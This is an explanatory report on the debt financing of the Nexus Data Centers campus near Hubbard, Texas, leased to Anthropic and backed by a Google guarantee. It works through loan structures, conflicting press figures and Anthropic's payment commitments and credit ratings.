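# How the Nexus Data Centers campus in Texas, leased to Anthropic, is financed

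## What is being built, and how is a leased data center normally paid for?

Nexus Data Centers is building a campus of data centers near Hubbard, a small city in Hill County, Texas, about 70 miles south of Dallas. A data center is a building full of computers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. The campus will have its own gas-fired power plant. Its main tenant will be Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. Anthropic will rent the buildings, so Nexus has to raise the money to build them. *A $1.3bn loan will help build a Texas data centre for Anthropic* (The Next Web, 2026) summarizes an August 2026 Bloomberg report that put the project's debt at about $16 billion.

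Nexus declined to comment on that report, and most public information about the terms comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. Some of the published figures conflict, even basic ones such as the size of the site.

### The companies involved

Nexus is based in The Woodlands, north of Houston. Hubbard is its first campus, so lenders have no finished Nexus data center to judge it by, but they can look at the record of its founders, whom the company describes as infrastructure veterans. Its financial backer is Transition Equity Partners, a private equity firm founded in 2020 that specializes in energy infrastructure. The firm invested in December 2025, according to *Anthropic-Linked Nexus Data Centers Lining Up Roughly $15B in Bridge Financing*, from the credit-news service Octus. The two companies called the investment large but gave no figure. In Nexus' announcement, *Nexus Partners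 With Transition Equity Partners*, chief executive Ivan Van der Walt said the money would let the company secure critical equipment.

Anthropic won a competitive process to become the main tenant, Bloomberg reported. Google has agreed to cover certain payments if Anthropic fails to make them, and the computers on the campus will use Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). A separate financing will pay for the chips, according to an August 5, 2026 Financial Times report recounted in 董's *AI基建债成了烫手山芋* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The campus debt therefore covers the buildings and the power plant but not the chips, which may be the most expensive equipment on the site.

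A group of banks led by Morgan Stanley supplies roughly $15 billion. Eagle Point Credit Management, of Greenwich, Connecticut, is the largest investor in a further loan of about $1.3 billion, which ranks behind the banks' money for repayment. Eagle Point is a private lender, which means it lends money it manages for investors rather than deposits. It manages about $14 billion, less than the Hubbard package alone, but has a large role because it got involved early. Bloomberg reported that Eagle Point began work around September 2025 on a loan of about $150 million secured by the Hubbard land, and that it and Nexus then enlarged and reworked the deal several times.

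### The site and its timetable

The campus lies between Highway 171 and County Road 3369, just outside Hubbard. Published figures for its area range from 2,000 to 2,900 acres. In February 2026, The Lakelander, a local news outlet, gave about 2,000 in *Commissioners approve Hubbard data center reinvestment zone* (2026). The Financial Times gave 2,800 in its March report on the lease, according to a summary on the website Coinlive. Eagle Point gave about 2,900 when it announced an earlier loan that month, and Octus and Bloomberg later used the same figure.

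The acreage figures probably differ because sources are counting different parcels. Land purchases over time cannot explain the spread, because the Financial Times again reported about 2,000 acres in August. Baxtel's *Nexus*, a trade directory page, lists a 742-acre lot for the first building and land that Nexus holds to the north for a second campus called Bastion. Including Bastion could explain the higher totals, but this is a guess.

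Electrical capacity matters more than acreage to a tenant like Anthropic because it limits how many chips can run at once. It is measured in megawatts, and a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt. In December 2025, w.media's *Nexus Data Centers to develop a new sustainable AI data center* (2025) reported a plan for 600 megawatts. In March 2026, the Financial Times gave about 500 megawatts for the first phase, with room to grow to 7.7 gigawatts. In July, Reuters reported that the gas plant would be able to generate 1.6 gigawatts, and Tolomia's *Google is backstopping a $15 billion loan* (2026) repeated that figure. In August, w.media's *Eagle Point loan greenlights first phase of Nexus’ hyperscale campus* (2026) gave 600 megawatts as the upper limit for the whole campus. That limit is probably left over from the first proposal, since the planned gas plant is more than twice as large.

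The numbers fit together reasonably well if the present plan is four buildings of 400 megawatts each, or 1.6 gigawatts in total. Nexus told Hill County in February that it expected to build four, and the project tracker Cleanview lists buildings 2 and 4 at 400 megawatts each, with building 4 expected in 2029. This is weak confirmation, since Cleanview may have divided the plant's output by four, and a site with no grid supply would normally have some spare generation. The 7.7 gigawatt figure is best read as an ambition for the land. The debt Nexus has raised so far pays for only a first phase.

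Texas keeps a register of construction projects to check that disabled people can access them, and the register includes the first two Hubbard buildings. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) for building 1 lists a start date of January 6, 2026 and an end date of October 29, 2027. The department's entry for building 2 lists June 30, 2026 and January 5, 2028. Each building has 491,378 square feet of floor space and an estimated cost of $400 million.

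Those dates conflict with the March report that the site would provide about 500 megawatts by the end of 2026, ten months before the first building is due. The March figure may have referred to electricity rather than finished halls, since an Eagle Point manager spoke that month of a "path to power within the next 12 months". Alternatively, the source may have been optimistic or the schedule may have slipped. The register deserves more weight because its dates come from the project's own side and apply to particular buildings, but they are also forecasts.

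The registered cost of $400 million per building almost certainly leaves out the power plant and most of the electrical and cooling equipment. At 400 megawatts per building, it comes to $1 million per megawatt. By comparison, the developer EdgeCore borrowed $1.5 billion to build about 114 megawatts in Northern Virginia, or about $13 million per megawatt, according to the law firm Davis Polk's notice *EdgeCore Digital Infrastructure $1.5 billion financing of two data centers*. At the registered cost, all four Hubbard buildings would total $1.6 billion, a tenth of the debt package.

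Nexus will also not have a local tax deal. It had asked Hill County for a ten-year agreement to make fixed payments in place of property tax, which Megan Claydon, a Nexus finance executive, said would give both sides predictable figures. Residents objected, and on April 7 the county judge announced that Nexus had withdrawn its request without telling the county why, according to The Lakelander's *Nexus pulls out of county tax abatement negotiations* (2026). This matters slightly to lenders because a project pays its taxes before its debts.

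### From a signed lease to a construction loan

A developer with no finished projects can borrow billions of dollars against a tenant's promise to pay rent, though not on its own credit. The usual method is project finance, in which lenders make a loan to a company that owns a single project. The project's income repays the loan, and its assets secure it.

The developer first sets up the separate company. At Hubbard, the state register lists Nexus Data Centers Hubbard LLC as the owner of both buildings. Eagle Point made its earlier loans to another subsidiary, Nexus Apex Holdings. If the project fails, its lenders can seize it but normally have no claim on the developer's other assets. Likewise, if the developer gets into trouble elsewhere, its other creditors cannot easily seize the project.

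Until a tenant signs, the new company has no income to borrow against, so it has to pay for land, permits and equipment deposits with its owners' money or with expensive loans secured on the land. Octus found one such loan in a securities filing. At the end of 2025, Nexus Apex Holdings was paying Eagle Point a floating interest rate 11 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark US overnight rate.

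The next step is the lease, in which the tenant commits, typically for ten years or more, to pay rent from the day the building is ready for the tenant's computers. Lenders read this contract more closely than any other, checking whether it runs longer than the debt, whether the tenant can leave early, and how late the building can be before the tenant can cancel.

Once the lease is signed, the project company pledges the rent to its lenders and gives them a mortgage over the land and buildings. The lenders usually also get a pledge over the shares in the project company, so that after a default they can take over the whole business with the lease still running. The tenant pays rent into an account that the lenders control. The money goes first to running costs and taxes, then to interest and repayments, and to the owners only when those payments are up to date.

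The lenders commit the full sum at the start but pay it out in installments as work proceeds, generally after an independent engineer has confirmed each stage. Bankers call this a "delayed draw" loan, and the EdgeCore loans were of this type. The borrower saves interest because it pays the full rate only on the money it has drawn. A half-built data center earns no rent, so part of the loan usually goes toward interest. This makes delay expensive, since at an assumed rate of 6%, interest on $15 billion of fully drawn debt is $75 million a month.

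Developers make a final investment decision when the money is in place and they commit to build. Eagle Point said its $1.3 billion loan in August 2026 allowed Nexus to reach that point. According to the dates in the state register, work on the first building had started seven months earlier, so the owners and early lenders had been paying for construction before the rest of the money was certain.

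When the building passes its tests, the tenant moves in and starts paying rent. The largest risks, late completion and cost overruns, have then passed, so the project company can refinance, which means repaying the construction debt with new long-term debt at a lower rate. Refinancing suits banks, which prefer to lend for a few years and reuse the money, as well as insurers and pension funds, which want steady income for decades.

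Hubbard departs from this pattern because its bank loans are expected to be replaced before construction is finished. Octus reported that the banks expected bonds or other loans to replace theirs in the fall of 2026, about a year before the first building was due. The Financial Times reported that they meant to start refinancing as soon as Nexus had drawn the money. Buyers of the new debt would therefore take on the construction risks that banks usually carry until the buildings are finished.

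Most leased data centers buy electricity from the grid, so their lenders need to understand only a building and a tenant. At the Nexus campus, the same debt pays for both the data center and its power plant. The Financial Times reported that this complicates the deal, because lenders have to assess and price two quite different sets of risks.

### The credit terms in one invented example

Suppose a developer builds a small data center for $100 million. The owners put in $10 million. A bank lends $75 million at 6% interest as senior debt, meaning the bank is repaid first and has first claim on the project's assets. A private lender adds $15 million at 12% as mezzanine debt, which ranks after the senior debt and ahead of the owners. The rent should bring in $9 million a year after running costs. The table shows who gets what in a normal year, in a year when the rent comes up short, and after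 a failure in which the lenders sell the building for $80 million. It leaves out repayments of principal for simplicity.

| | Money put in | Normal year, $9m of rent | Bad year, $5m of rent | Forced sale at $80m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior debt | $75m | $4.5m | $4.5m | $75m |
| Mezzanine debt | $15m | $1.8m | $0.5m | $5m |
| Owners | $10m | $2.7m | nothing | nothing |

The senior lender loses nothing in either mishap. The mezzanine lender loses two thirds of its money in the forced sale, and the extra interest it charges is compensation for that risk.

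Now suppose that the senior debt starts as a bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower plans to repay with longer-term borrowing. The bank lends the $75 million for two years, and the project company plans to sell a 15-year bond before then. If it cannot sell the bond, the company cannot repay the bank, even if the tenant has never missed a month's rent.

The tenant in this example is a young company, and the bank doubts that it will last 15 years. A much larger company therefore signs a guarantee, or backstop, promising to pay the rent if the tenant does not. The bank can then rely on the larger company for its money, but how well it is protected depends on the guarantee's wording. For example, a guarantee of rent does not protect the bank if the building burns down half finished, because no rent is due yet.

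Before selling the bond, the project company asks a rating agency to grade it. The agencies use a letter scale that starts at AAA, and any bond rated below BBB- (or its equivalent) is called "junk", or "high-yield" by those selling it. Junk bonds carry a higher risk of default, though many are repaid in full. Many insurers and pension funds are allowed to hold few or none of them, so a project company with a junk-rated bond has fewer potential buyers and has to offer more interest.

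### Why the tenant's credit rating sets the price

The senior lender in the example depends only on the tenant's rent. If the tenant fails, the lender is left with a specialized building, perhaps far from any city, and has to find someone else who wants it. So the loan is about as likely to default as the tenant is to fail, and the tenant's credit rating is a published estimate of how likely that failure is.

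A little arithmetic shows how this feeds into the interest rate. Let *p* be the chance that the tenant fails within a year and *r* the interest rate on the loan. Assume that after a failure the lender recovers 60 cents for each dollar it lent, and that it could earn 5% elsewhere without risk. It breaks even when

(1 − *p*)(1 + *r*) + 0.6*p* = 1.05

The left side is the average amount the lender can expect to have at the end of the year for each dollar lent, given the two possible outcomes. The break-even rate is just over 5% for a very strong tenant, with one chance in a thousand of failing, and just under 6% for a tenant with one chance in fifty. Real lenders ask for more than break-even because they dislike uncertainty and have costs to cover, but they also charge more when the tenant is riskier. At the scale of Hubbard, one percentage point of interest on $15 billion is $150 million a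 year.

A stronger tenant also lets the developer borrow more. If the bank requires the yearly rent to be at least twice the yearly interest, rent of $9 million allows $4.5 million of interest, enough for a loan of $75 million at 6% or $90 million at 5%. With the larger loan, the developer no longer needs the mezzanine loan at 12%.

Anthropic's backing has not been enough to make a project's debt cheap. In October 2026, *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported high interest rates and a credit-rating provision on debt for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway, and interpreted them as signs that lenders were nervous. Lenders can rely on a guarantor with a better credit rating than the tenant's, and Google, which has an investment-grade rating, fills that role at Hubbard. The guarantee protects lenders only while it is in force. According to the Financial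 Times, Google's backing takes effect once the data center is complete, investors bear the risk of delays and overruns until then, and the bonds were likely to get a junk rating as a result.

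## How did the plan change between March and July 2026?

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Google was close to a deal to help finance the first phase at Hubbard, which would cost more than $5 billion, and that it might lend some of the money itself. By the end of July, banks were negotiating to lend $15 billion, and Google's role was to guarantee payments that Anthropic would owe. The companies said little publicly about either plan, so the evidence for the change is mostly press reports, some of which repeat earlier ones.

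### The money that came before the banks

Nexus began construction before any bank lent to it. In December 2025, when it announced an investment from Transition Equity Partners, it said that construction had begun earlier that year. The state register lists the first building as started in January 2026, so the earlier work was probably site preparation. Transition received equity, a share of the business, so it has no right to repayment and would be paid last if the company failed. Brent Wahl joined Nexus as chief financial officer at the same time as the investment.

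Eagle Point was lending to Nexus in the same months. It first planned the land-backed loan of about $150 million, and the plan grew over the following months, according to 金融界's *Anthropic关联数据中心获13亿美元私募信贷贷款，AI基建融资再添巨型交易* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's August report. On March 12, 2026, Eagle Point announced the second of two senior secured loans to Nexus Apex Holdings. Jennifer Powers, its head of infrastructure credit, called them "two nine-figure financings", so together they came to at least $200 million.

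These loans were probably secured by more than land. Nate Morse, Eagle Point's head of strategic credit, described them as asset-backed, praised Nexus' control of scarce gas engines, and credited a team that specializes in equipment finance. The engines are better security than land outside Hubbard because a lender can move them and sell them to other developers who are waiting for engines.

The loan that Octus found in a securities filing was expensive, with an interest rate 11 percentage points above three-month SOFR. If SOFR is 3.7%, roughly its level at the end of 2025, the full rate would be 14.7%, and a year's interest on an illustrative $150 million would be about $22 million. The exact level of SOFR matters little, because the 11-point margin alone accounts for $16.5 million of that interest, and a one-point change in SOFR changes the total by only $1.5 million.

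Houlihan Lokey's *BDC Monitor* (2025) tracks loans held by business development companies, funds that lend mainly to mid-sized businesses. In the third quarter of 2025, the median new loan with first claim on the borrower's assets paid 5 percentage points over SOFR, and the median loan with second claim paid 6.5. Eagle Point charged more than either, even though it had first claim. At the median first-claim margin, the $150 million loan would have cost about $13 million a year in interest.

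A margin of 11 points implies a large risk of failure. Suppose the lender would recover 60 cents on the dollar if the borrower failed, and could earn 3.7% elsewhere without risk. At a rate of 14.7%, the lender would break even if the borrower had about a one-in-five chance of failing within the year, compared with one in ten for the ordinary loan. Eagle Point wanted a profit, so it must have thought the true risk was lower than one in five, but it clearly considered Nexus riskier than an ordinary borrower.

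Before a tenant signs, the lender can expect repayment only from a later lender or a buyer, and either will normally wait for a lease. The land offers limited protection because its value also depends on a tenant signing. The $150 million loan works out to about $52,000 an acre over 2,900 acres, many times the usual price of Texas farmland. If no data center company had wanted the site, Eagle Point could not have recovered the loan by selling the site as farmland.

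Nexus had good reasons to accept such terms. The alternative was to sell more of the company, and the loans were small compared with what they made possible. Paying $22 million for a year to secure engines and keep building could easily be worthwhile, since interest on $15 billion at 6% comes to that much in about nine days.

It is unclear whether Nexus had a signed tenant when it took the second loan. Eagle Point named no tenant in its March 12 announcement. It called the campus "proposed" and described it as suitable for very large technology companies and for "neoclouds", smaller firms that rent out AI computing. Either Anthropic had not yet signed, or the parties were keeping the lease confidential. The first loan, from 2025, was more likely made without a lease.

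Van der Walt later credited Eagle Point with supporting four financings, according to w.media. The two secured loans and the August 2026 loan are three of these. The fourth may have been an increase in one of the early loans, since Bloomberg reported that the two companies raised the amount several times.

### What the Financial Times reported in March

The Financial Times published its report on March 27, two weeks after Eagle Point's announcement. The report cited people familiar with the matter, and neither Google nor Anthropic had commented publicly on the plans, according to The Energy Mag's *Google Backs $5B Texas Data Center for Anthropic, Deepening AI Infrastructure Push*.

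Summaries of the report differ on what Google would do. The Energy Mag wrote that Google was likely to offer construction financing alongside the banks. Telecomlive's *Google nears massive financing agreement for Anthropic’s 500-megawatt data center project* reported more cautiously that Google would settle its backing in the coming weeks and that this "could include" construction loans. The headline summary in Ben's Bites' *Google nears a deal to help finance Nexus Data Centers' Texas campus* also did not specify the form of Google's help. The cautious wording is probably closer to the original, because summaries tend to drop qualifications. By July, Octus was describing Google as "reportedly providing construction financing".

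The newspaper reported in March that Anthropic had already leased the site, construction was under way, and Eagle Point had supplied early debt. The rest of its report was a forecast. The table compares the March report with what the press was reporting by July 31.

| | March 27 | July 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitment | Site leased | Four leases and a contract to buy power |
| Google's support | Deal expected within weeks | Guarantee of Anthropic's payments |
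| Loans from Google | Possible | No new report of any |
| Bank lending | Banks competing, with a deal expected by mid-year | $15 billion in advanced talks |
| Scale | First phase of about 500 megawatts, costing more than $5 billion | Gas plant of 1.6 gigawatts |

The forecast for the banks was about right on the timing of the deal, which they were close to reaching a month after mid-year, but badly wrong on its size.

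People involved also expected Alphabet, Google's parent company, to lower the cost of borrowing, which suggests that a guarantee was already under discussion in March. A promise from Google to pay if Anthropic did not would have made the banks' loans safer. Google's credit rating would not have had that effect if Google had only lent alongside the banks on equal terms. The evidence is not conclusive, because Google could also have helped the banks by making a loan that ranked behind theirs.

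### From a loan to a guarantee

On June 11, the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic had signed preliminary agreements for more than a dozen US data center leases totaling over 1 gigawatt. Anthropic planned to operate the sites itself. Its executives had discussed having Google guarantee the lease payments, according to Austin Globe's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. Google said it does not comment on rumors or speculation.

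Hubbard may not have been among those sites. A dozen leases totaling a little over 1 gigawatt would average less than 100 megawatts each, far below the capacity planned for Hubbard. The Information also called the agreements preliminary, while the Financial Times had reported a lease at Hubbard in March. The June report is still relevant to Hubbard because it shows that Anthropic wanted the same kind of help at many sites. Google would have needed billions of dollars in cash to lend at each one, whereas a guarantee requires cash only if Anthropic fails to pay.

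Octus was the first to report the larger sum for Hubbard. By July 28, it had reported that a group of banks was arranging a bridge loan of roughly $15 billion. It did not mention a guarantee, and its account of Google's role came from the March report.

The guarantee at Hubbard became public two days later. On July 30, The Wall Street Journal reported that Morgan Stanley was leading the banks and that Google had guaranteed billions of dollars of Anthropic's lease and power payments, according to Newsquawk's *Banks in talks to lend USD 15bln for Anthropic data centre*. The Chinese business news service Yicai carried the same news early on July 31, Beijing time. Its brief, 第一财经's *谷歌担保背书 Anthropic得州数据中心正洽谈融资150 亿美元* (2026), specified four data center leases and a contract for power from the on-site plant.

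CNBC reported that the $15 billion consisted of a $14 billion bridge loan and a revolving credit facility, which Nexus could draw on, repay and draw on again. The credit facility would therefore be about $1 billion. The terms could still change, according to The Energy Mag's *Nexus Seeks $15B for Anthropic Texas AI Data Center With Google Backstop*.

Reports also differed on whether the guarantee was already in force. The Journal's sources said Google had provided it, while Techstrong IT listed it among the proposed terms, along with a Google stake in the project. Both could be true if Google had agreed to the wording and would sign when the banks did.

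Google probably never lent money to the project. In the detailed July accounts of the deal, banks lend and Google backs Anthropic. In August, according to The Next Web, Bloomberg reported that Google had agreed to guarantee the senior debt. Google could still have been an investor in the $1.3 billion loan, since Bloomberg named only the largest one, Eagle Point. It could also have made a short-term loan in the spring that no journalist heard about. There is no direct evidence that it did either.

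The change matters because a construction lender and a guarantor of rent bear different risks. Suppose Google had agreed to lend $5 billion and the work had stopped for good after half the money was spent. A company with an unfinished building would have owed Google $2.5 billion. As guarantor of the rent, Google would owe nothing at that point, which fits the later Financial Times report that its backing takes effect on completion. If Google did consider lending in March, the final arrangement moved the construction risk from Google to the banks and to anyone who buys the debt from them before the buildings are finished.

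Banks already making similar loans to other developers had reason to accept this, because they needed Google's guarantee more than its cash. Octus noted that Morgan Stanley had also led about $5.5 billion in financing for Crusoe, another AI infrastructure company, through a bridge loan and a revolving credit facility. Those lenders also expected bonds to repay the bridge loan. Newsquawk described guarantees for third-party developers as the standard way to finance large data centers by then.

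### Why the sum tripled

None of these reports explains why the borrowing grew from about $5 billion to $15 billion. The most likely explanation is that the loan covers slightly more than three times as much capacity, at a similar amount per megawatt. In March, the first phase was to provide about 500 megawatts for more than $5 billion, or at least $10 million per megawatt. In July, the gas plant was to generate 1.6 gigawatts and the debt was $15 billion, or about $9.4 million per megawatt.

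The two figures are not directly comparable, because the March figure was a minimum for the cost of the project and the July figure counts only bank debt. Generating capacity is also a poor measure of the power the tenant can use, since a site without a grid connection needs spare engines or turbines. If only 1.2 gigawatts were available to Anthropic at any time, the July debt would come to $12.5 million per usable megawatt, a quarter more than in March. Higher costs may therefore account for part of the increase, but probably not most of it.

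The four leases also suggest that the plan grew. Nexus had already told Hill County in February that it expected to build four data centers, so the change was probably in how many the banks would finance at once. The registration of the second building in June is weak evidence for this. However, *Nexus DC Files Application for Dallas Data Center Project* (Oladimeji, 2026) still cited the old 600-megawatt plan on June 27. If the enlarged plan existed by then, the trade press had not yet reported it.

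Anthropic may well have planned on fewer buildings at first, then taken four as its funding and the demand for its models grew. In April it announced that Alphabet planned to invest up to $40 billion in it, and in late May it raised $65 billion, as Austin Globe reported. However, no report says that Anthropic enlarged its lease, and it may have had options on the extra buildings from the start.

The power plant is a weaker explanation, because gas was part of the plan from the beginning. According to w.media, a preliminary water supply agreement in June 2025 was already for a 600-megawatt campus powered by natural gas. But the March figure of $5 billion might have excluded the plant, for example if Nexus had planned to finance it separately. At an assumed $2 million per megawatt, 1.6 gigawatts of generation would cost $3.2 billion. Adding that to the March figure gives $8.2 billion and leaves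 almost $7 billion unexplained, so the banks would still have to be financing more data center space.

In Eagle Point's March 12 announcement, Nexus described its Texas campus as fully permitted, but Baxtel's entry, which covers events up to April, lists the gas plant's state air permit as pending. The plant's growth may explain the discrepancy, if Nexus had a permit for a smaller plant and needed another for the larger one. Nexus may also have been using "fully permitted" loosely.

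Financing costs add a smaller amount. Interest would come to about $675 million if an average of half the $15 billion were outstanding over 18 months of construction at 6%. Some of the new money may also have repaid Eagle Point's early loans. That would have been sensible at 14.7%, but it would account for only a few hundred million dollars. The chips cannot explain the rise because they are financed separately.

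In March, the Financial Times used "first phase" for about 500 megawatts costing more than $5 billion. In August, Eagle Point said its loan completed the financing of "the first phase", by which time the debt was about $16 billion. It is more likely that Nexus had decided to build much more of the campus at once than that the cost of the same buildings had risen so much.

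## What does Anthropic owe, and how reliable is its promise to pay?

Anthropic's rent and power payments are the Hubbard project's only known income. The company has signed four data center leases and a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy electricity from the 1.6-gigawatt gas plant on the site. Google guarantees some of these payments, but lenders still depend on Anthropic for the rest.

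### The leases and the power contract

The rent, the price of the power and the length of the contracts are not public, but a lease in Kentucky gives an idea of the length. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites a July 2026 securities filing by the developer TeraWulf, which had leased about 401 megawatts there to Anthropic for 20 years. TeraWulf is to deliver the space in late 2027 and early 2028, when the first two Hubbard buildings are also due. The tenant in Kentucky is Anthropic PBC, the main company. If a subsidiary signed the Hubbard leases, its promise to pay would be worth less unless Anthropic PBC guaranteed it.

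The size of the debt gives a rough idea of the payments. Repaying $16 billion in equal yearly installments over 20 years, at an assumed average interest rate of 7%, would take about $1.5 billion a year. Lenders usually require a project's income to exceed its debt payments by some margin, so Anthropic might pay about $2 billion a year on top of fuel and running costs. That is 3% of its annual revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. The Hubbard payments alone could hardly ruin Anthropic, so the danger to the project's lenders comes mainly from Anthropic's other purchase commitments.

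### Why one loan pays for the buildings and the plant

The campus will run on behind-the-meter power, which is electricity generated and used on site without passing through the public grid. Its main attraction is speed. Anthropic told investors in November that power plants, lines and grid connections can take years to build and that data center developers compete for electricity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026).

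The data center buildings and the power plant are each worth little without the other. A tenant will not willingly pay full rent for a building without electricity, and the plant has no other obvious customer nearby. If different lenders financed the two, one could seize the buildings after a default while someone else controlled their power supply. A single loan secured on both avoids that problem, which is probably why Nexus and its banks financed them together, although they have not explained the choice publicly.

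The combination is harder to price, as the Financial Times reported. Besides judging the tenant and the building schedule, a lender has to estimate when the generators will arrive, how often they will break down, whether the pipeline can carry enough gas, and how these risks affect each other.

Suppose the buildings and the plant each have an 80% chance of being ready on time. Full rent starts only when both are ready. If the two schedules are unrelated, the chance that full rent starts on time is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If the same shortage of electricians would delay both, the chance could be as high as 80%. If they are never late together, it falls to 60%. So a lender that correctly estimates the chance of delay for each can still misjudge the chance that full rent starts on time, and there are few finished campuses of this kind to learn from.

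The campus's power plant also can't sell to the grid if its customer fails, as most plants can, and its data center can't buy from the grid if the plant fails, as most data centers can. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, argued that a gas plant built for Anthropic depends above all on the company's ability to keep paying for two decades, whereas a lender whose loan is secured by chips can at least seize them.

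That is slightly too pessimistic for Hubbard, because generators can be moved and sold. Anthropic agreed in September to take over another company's orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators for about $3.4 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited by EconoTimes. At that price per megawatt, generators for Hubbard would be worth about a fifth of the project's debt. But generators sell for that much because AI companies are short of power. If Anthropic failed, the shortage might well be over, and the generators would sell for much less.

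### The general terms in Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, is the best official source on its contracts. The terms below cover all its sites and show how Anthropic tends to buy space and power, but the Hubbard contracts may differ.

Some of Anthropic's power and data center contracts run for an initial 20 years, and the price rises every year, according to Global Data Center Hub. If it rose 2% a year, the payment in the last year would be 46% higher than in the first. The contracts also include take-or-pay terms for computing, which means Anthropic pays for an agreed amount whether or not it uses it. At planned sites with their own gas plants, Anthropic pays for the fuel, with no cap on the cost.

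Hubbard is that kind of site, so its power contract probably passes on the fuel cost too. For example, a plant with an average output of 1.2 gigawatts and typical efficiency would burn about 90 million MMBtu (million British thermal units, the standard US unit for buying gas) a year. Each extra dollar per MMBtu would then cost Anthropic about $90 million a year. If the price rose from $3 to $9, Anthropic would pay an extra $540 million a year, which is painful but small compared with its revenue. Passing on the fuel cost protects the lenders, because a project that sold power at a fixed price could run out of money when gas prices rose, even if its tenant paid in full.

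By June 30, Anthropic had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. These probably cover chips as well as buildings. If Anthropic had signed the Hubbard leases by then, the total includes them. The whole campus, at $2 billion a year for 20 years, would make up about an eighth of the total. But the leases in the total start between 2026 and 2028, and the tracker Cleanview expects Hubbard's fourth building in 2029. Either Anthropic signed for that building after June or Cleanview's date is too late.

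Some of Anthropic's obligations lapse if the other side cannot deliver. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines a revised filing of November 2, in which Anthropic put its total commitments at about $895.4 billion. Of this, $213.8 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as the supplier's ability to raise money. Anthropic also warned investors that capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive if its partners lost their financing. Nexus is a partner that depends on such financing. It is not known whether the Hubbard leases have such a condition, but a lender to a half-built campus would want to know how late Nexus can be before Anthropic may leave.

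### What the credit ratings show

In June 2026, the rating agency KBRA rated Anthropic BB+, the highest junk grade. The outlook was stable, meaning that KBRA did not expect to change the rating soon. The rating became public only in October, when the Financial Times obtained documents about it. *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, by 许, summarizes the newspaper's report.

Anthropic gave KBRA its revenue, adjusted operating income and a forecast for the second quarter, but not its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. The analysts had to make their own assumptions, and they used a risk score instead of a full financial model. The rating is best read as a cautious early guess, and it predates the public filing and the share sale.

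Moody's, S&P and Fitch matter more to most bond buyers, but none of them had rated Anthropic by November 23. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic's bankers had been pressing for a quick investment-grade rating. On October 30, *FT* (EconoTimes, 2026) relayed that the investment firm Blackstone, which had expected an investment-grade rating, now told investors that Anthropic could get a junk one. Blackstone had helped arrange an earlier financing for Anthropic's chips, so it knew the company's credit better than most.

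The Wall Street Journal reported on November 23 that managers of large bond funds also expected a rating in the BB range, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026). International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026) linked the worry to doubts about whether the business could generate enough cash for its infrastructure commitments. The managers' view agrees with KBRA's, although they would buy the debt and would gain from a low rating because it brings buyers more interest.

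### Losses, growth and cash

Anthropic is financially stronger than its headline losses suggest. Its net loss for the first half of 2026 was almost $81 billion, but Mowshowitz explained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that this came from the company's rising value, which forced it to revalue notes that convert into shares. This was not a cash loss, and Mowshowitz put the company's cash flow for the half-year at $3.9 billion.

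The operating result is a better guide. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, at higher prices, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

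Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, 12 times as much as a year earlier. But growth is slowing. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third, compared with $6.8 billion from the first to the second. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that computing costs were 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents.

Anthropic's customers can also leave much more easily than Anthropic can get out of its own commitments. About 80% of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or stop with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, but it has to pay $70.7 billion under its commitments in the 12 months after September 2026.

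Anthropic can easily afford that first year. Radar Digital put Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and available credit in September at $146.6 billion. In November Anthropic raised up to $119.5 billion more, with $93.5 billion from the public offering and $26 billion from a private sale of shares. A little of the public money went to existing shareholders, who were selling about 3% of the shares on offer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That leaves Anthropic with roughly $260 billion.

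The following years are less certain. In its final prospectus, Anthropic raised its total commitments to $900.9 billion, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. The payments up to 2030 average about $106 billion a year, well above its present annual revenue of about $68 billion. The table gives a rough calculation for that period, assuming that non-computing costs, excluding donation charges, stay at their third-quarter level of about $5.7 billion and that Anthropic buys no computing beyond its commitments.

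| October 2026 to December 2030 | Revenue stays at its third-quarter level | Revenue falls by a third |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and credit after the share sale | $260bn | $260bn |
| Revenue minus costs other than computing | $192bn | $96bn |
| Commitments due | $452bn | $452bn |
| Result | About zero | $96bn short |

Anthropic could barely reach 2031 without growing, and by then it would have used up its cash and credit and would still owe about $449 billion. The first column probably understates revenue, since the commitments would buy far more computing than Anthropic has now. The calculation also includes the $186.2 billion of commitments that were still conditional or open to termination in the final prospectus. But it ignores taxes and interest, and it assumes credit lines never have to be repaid.

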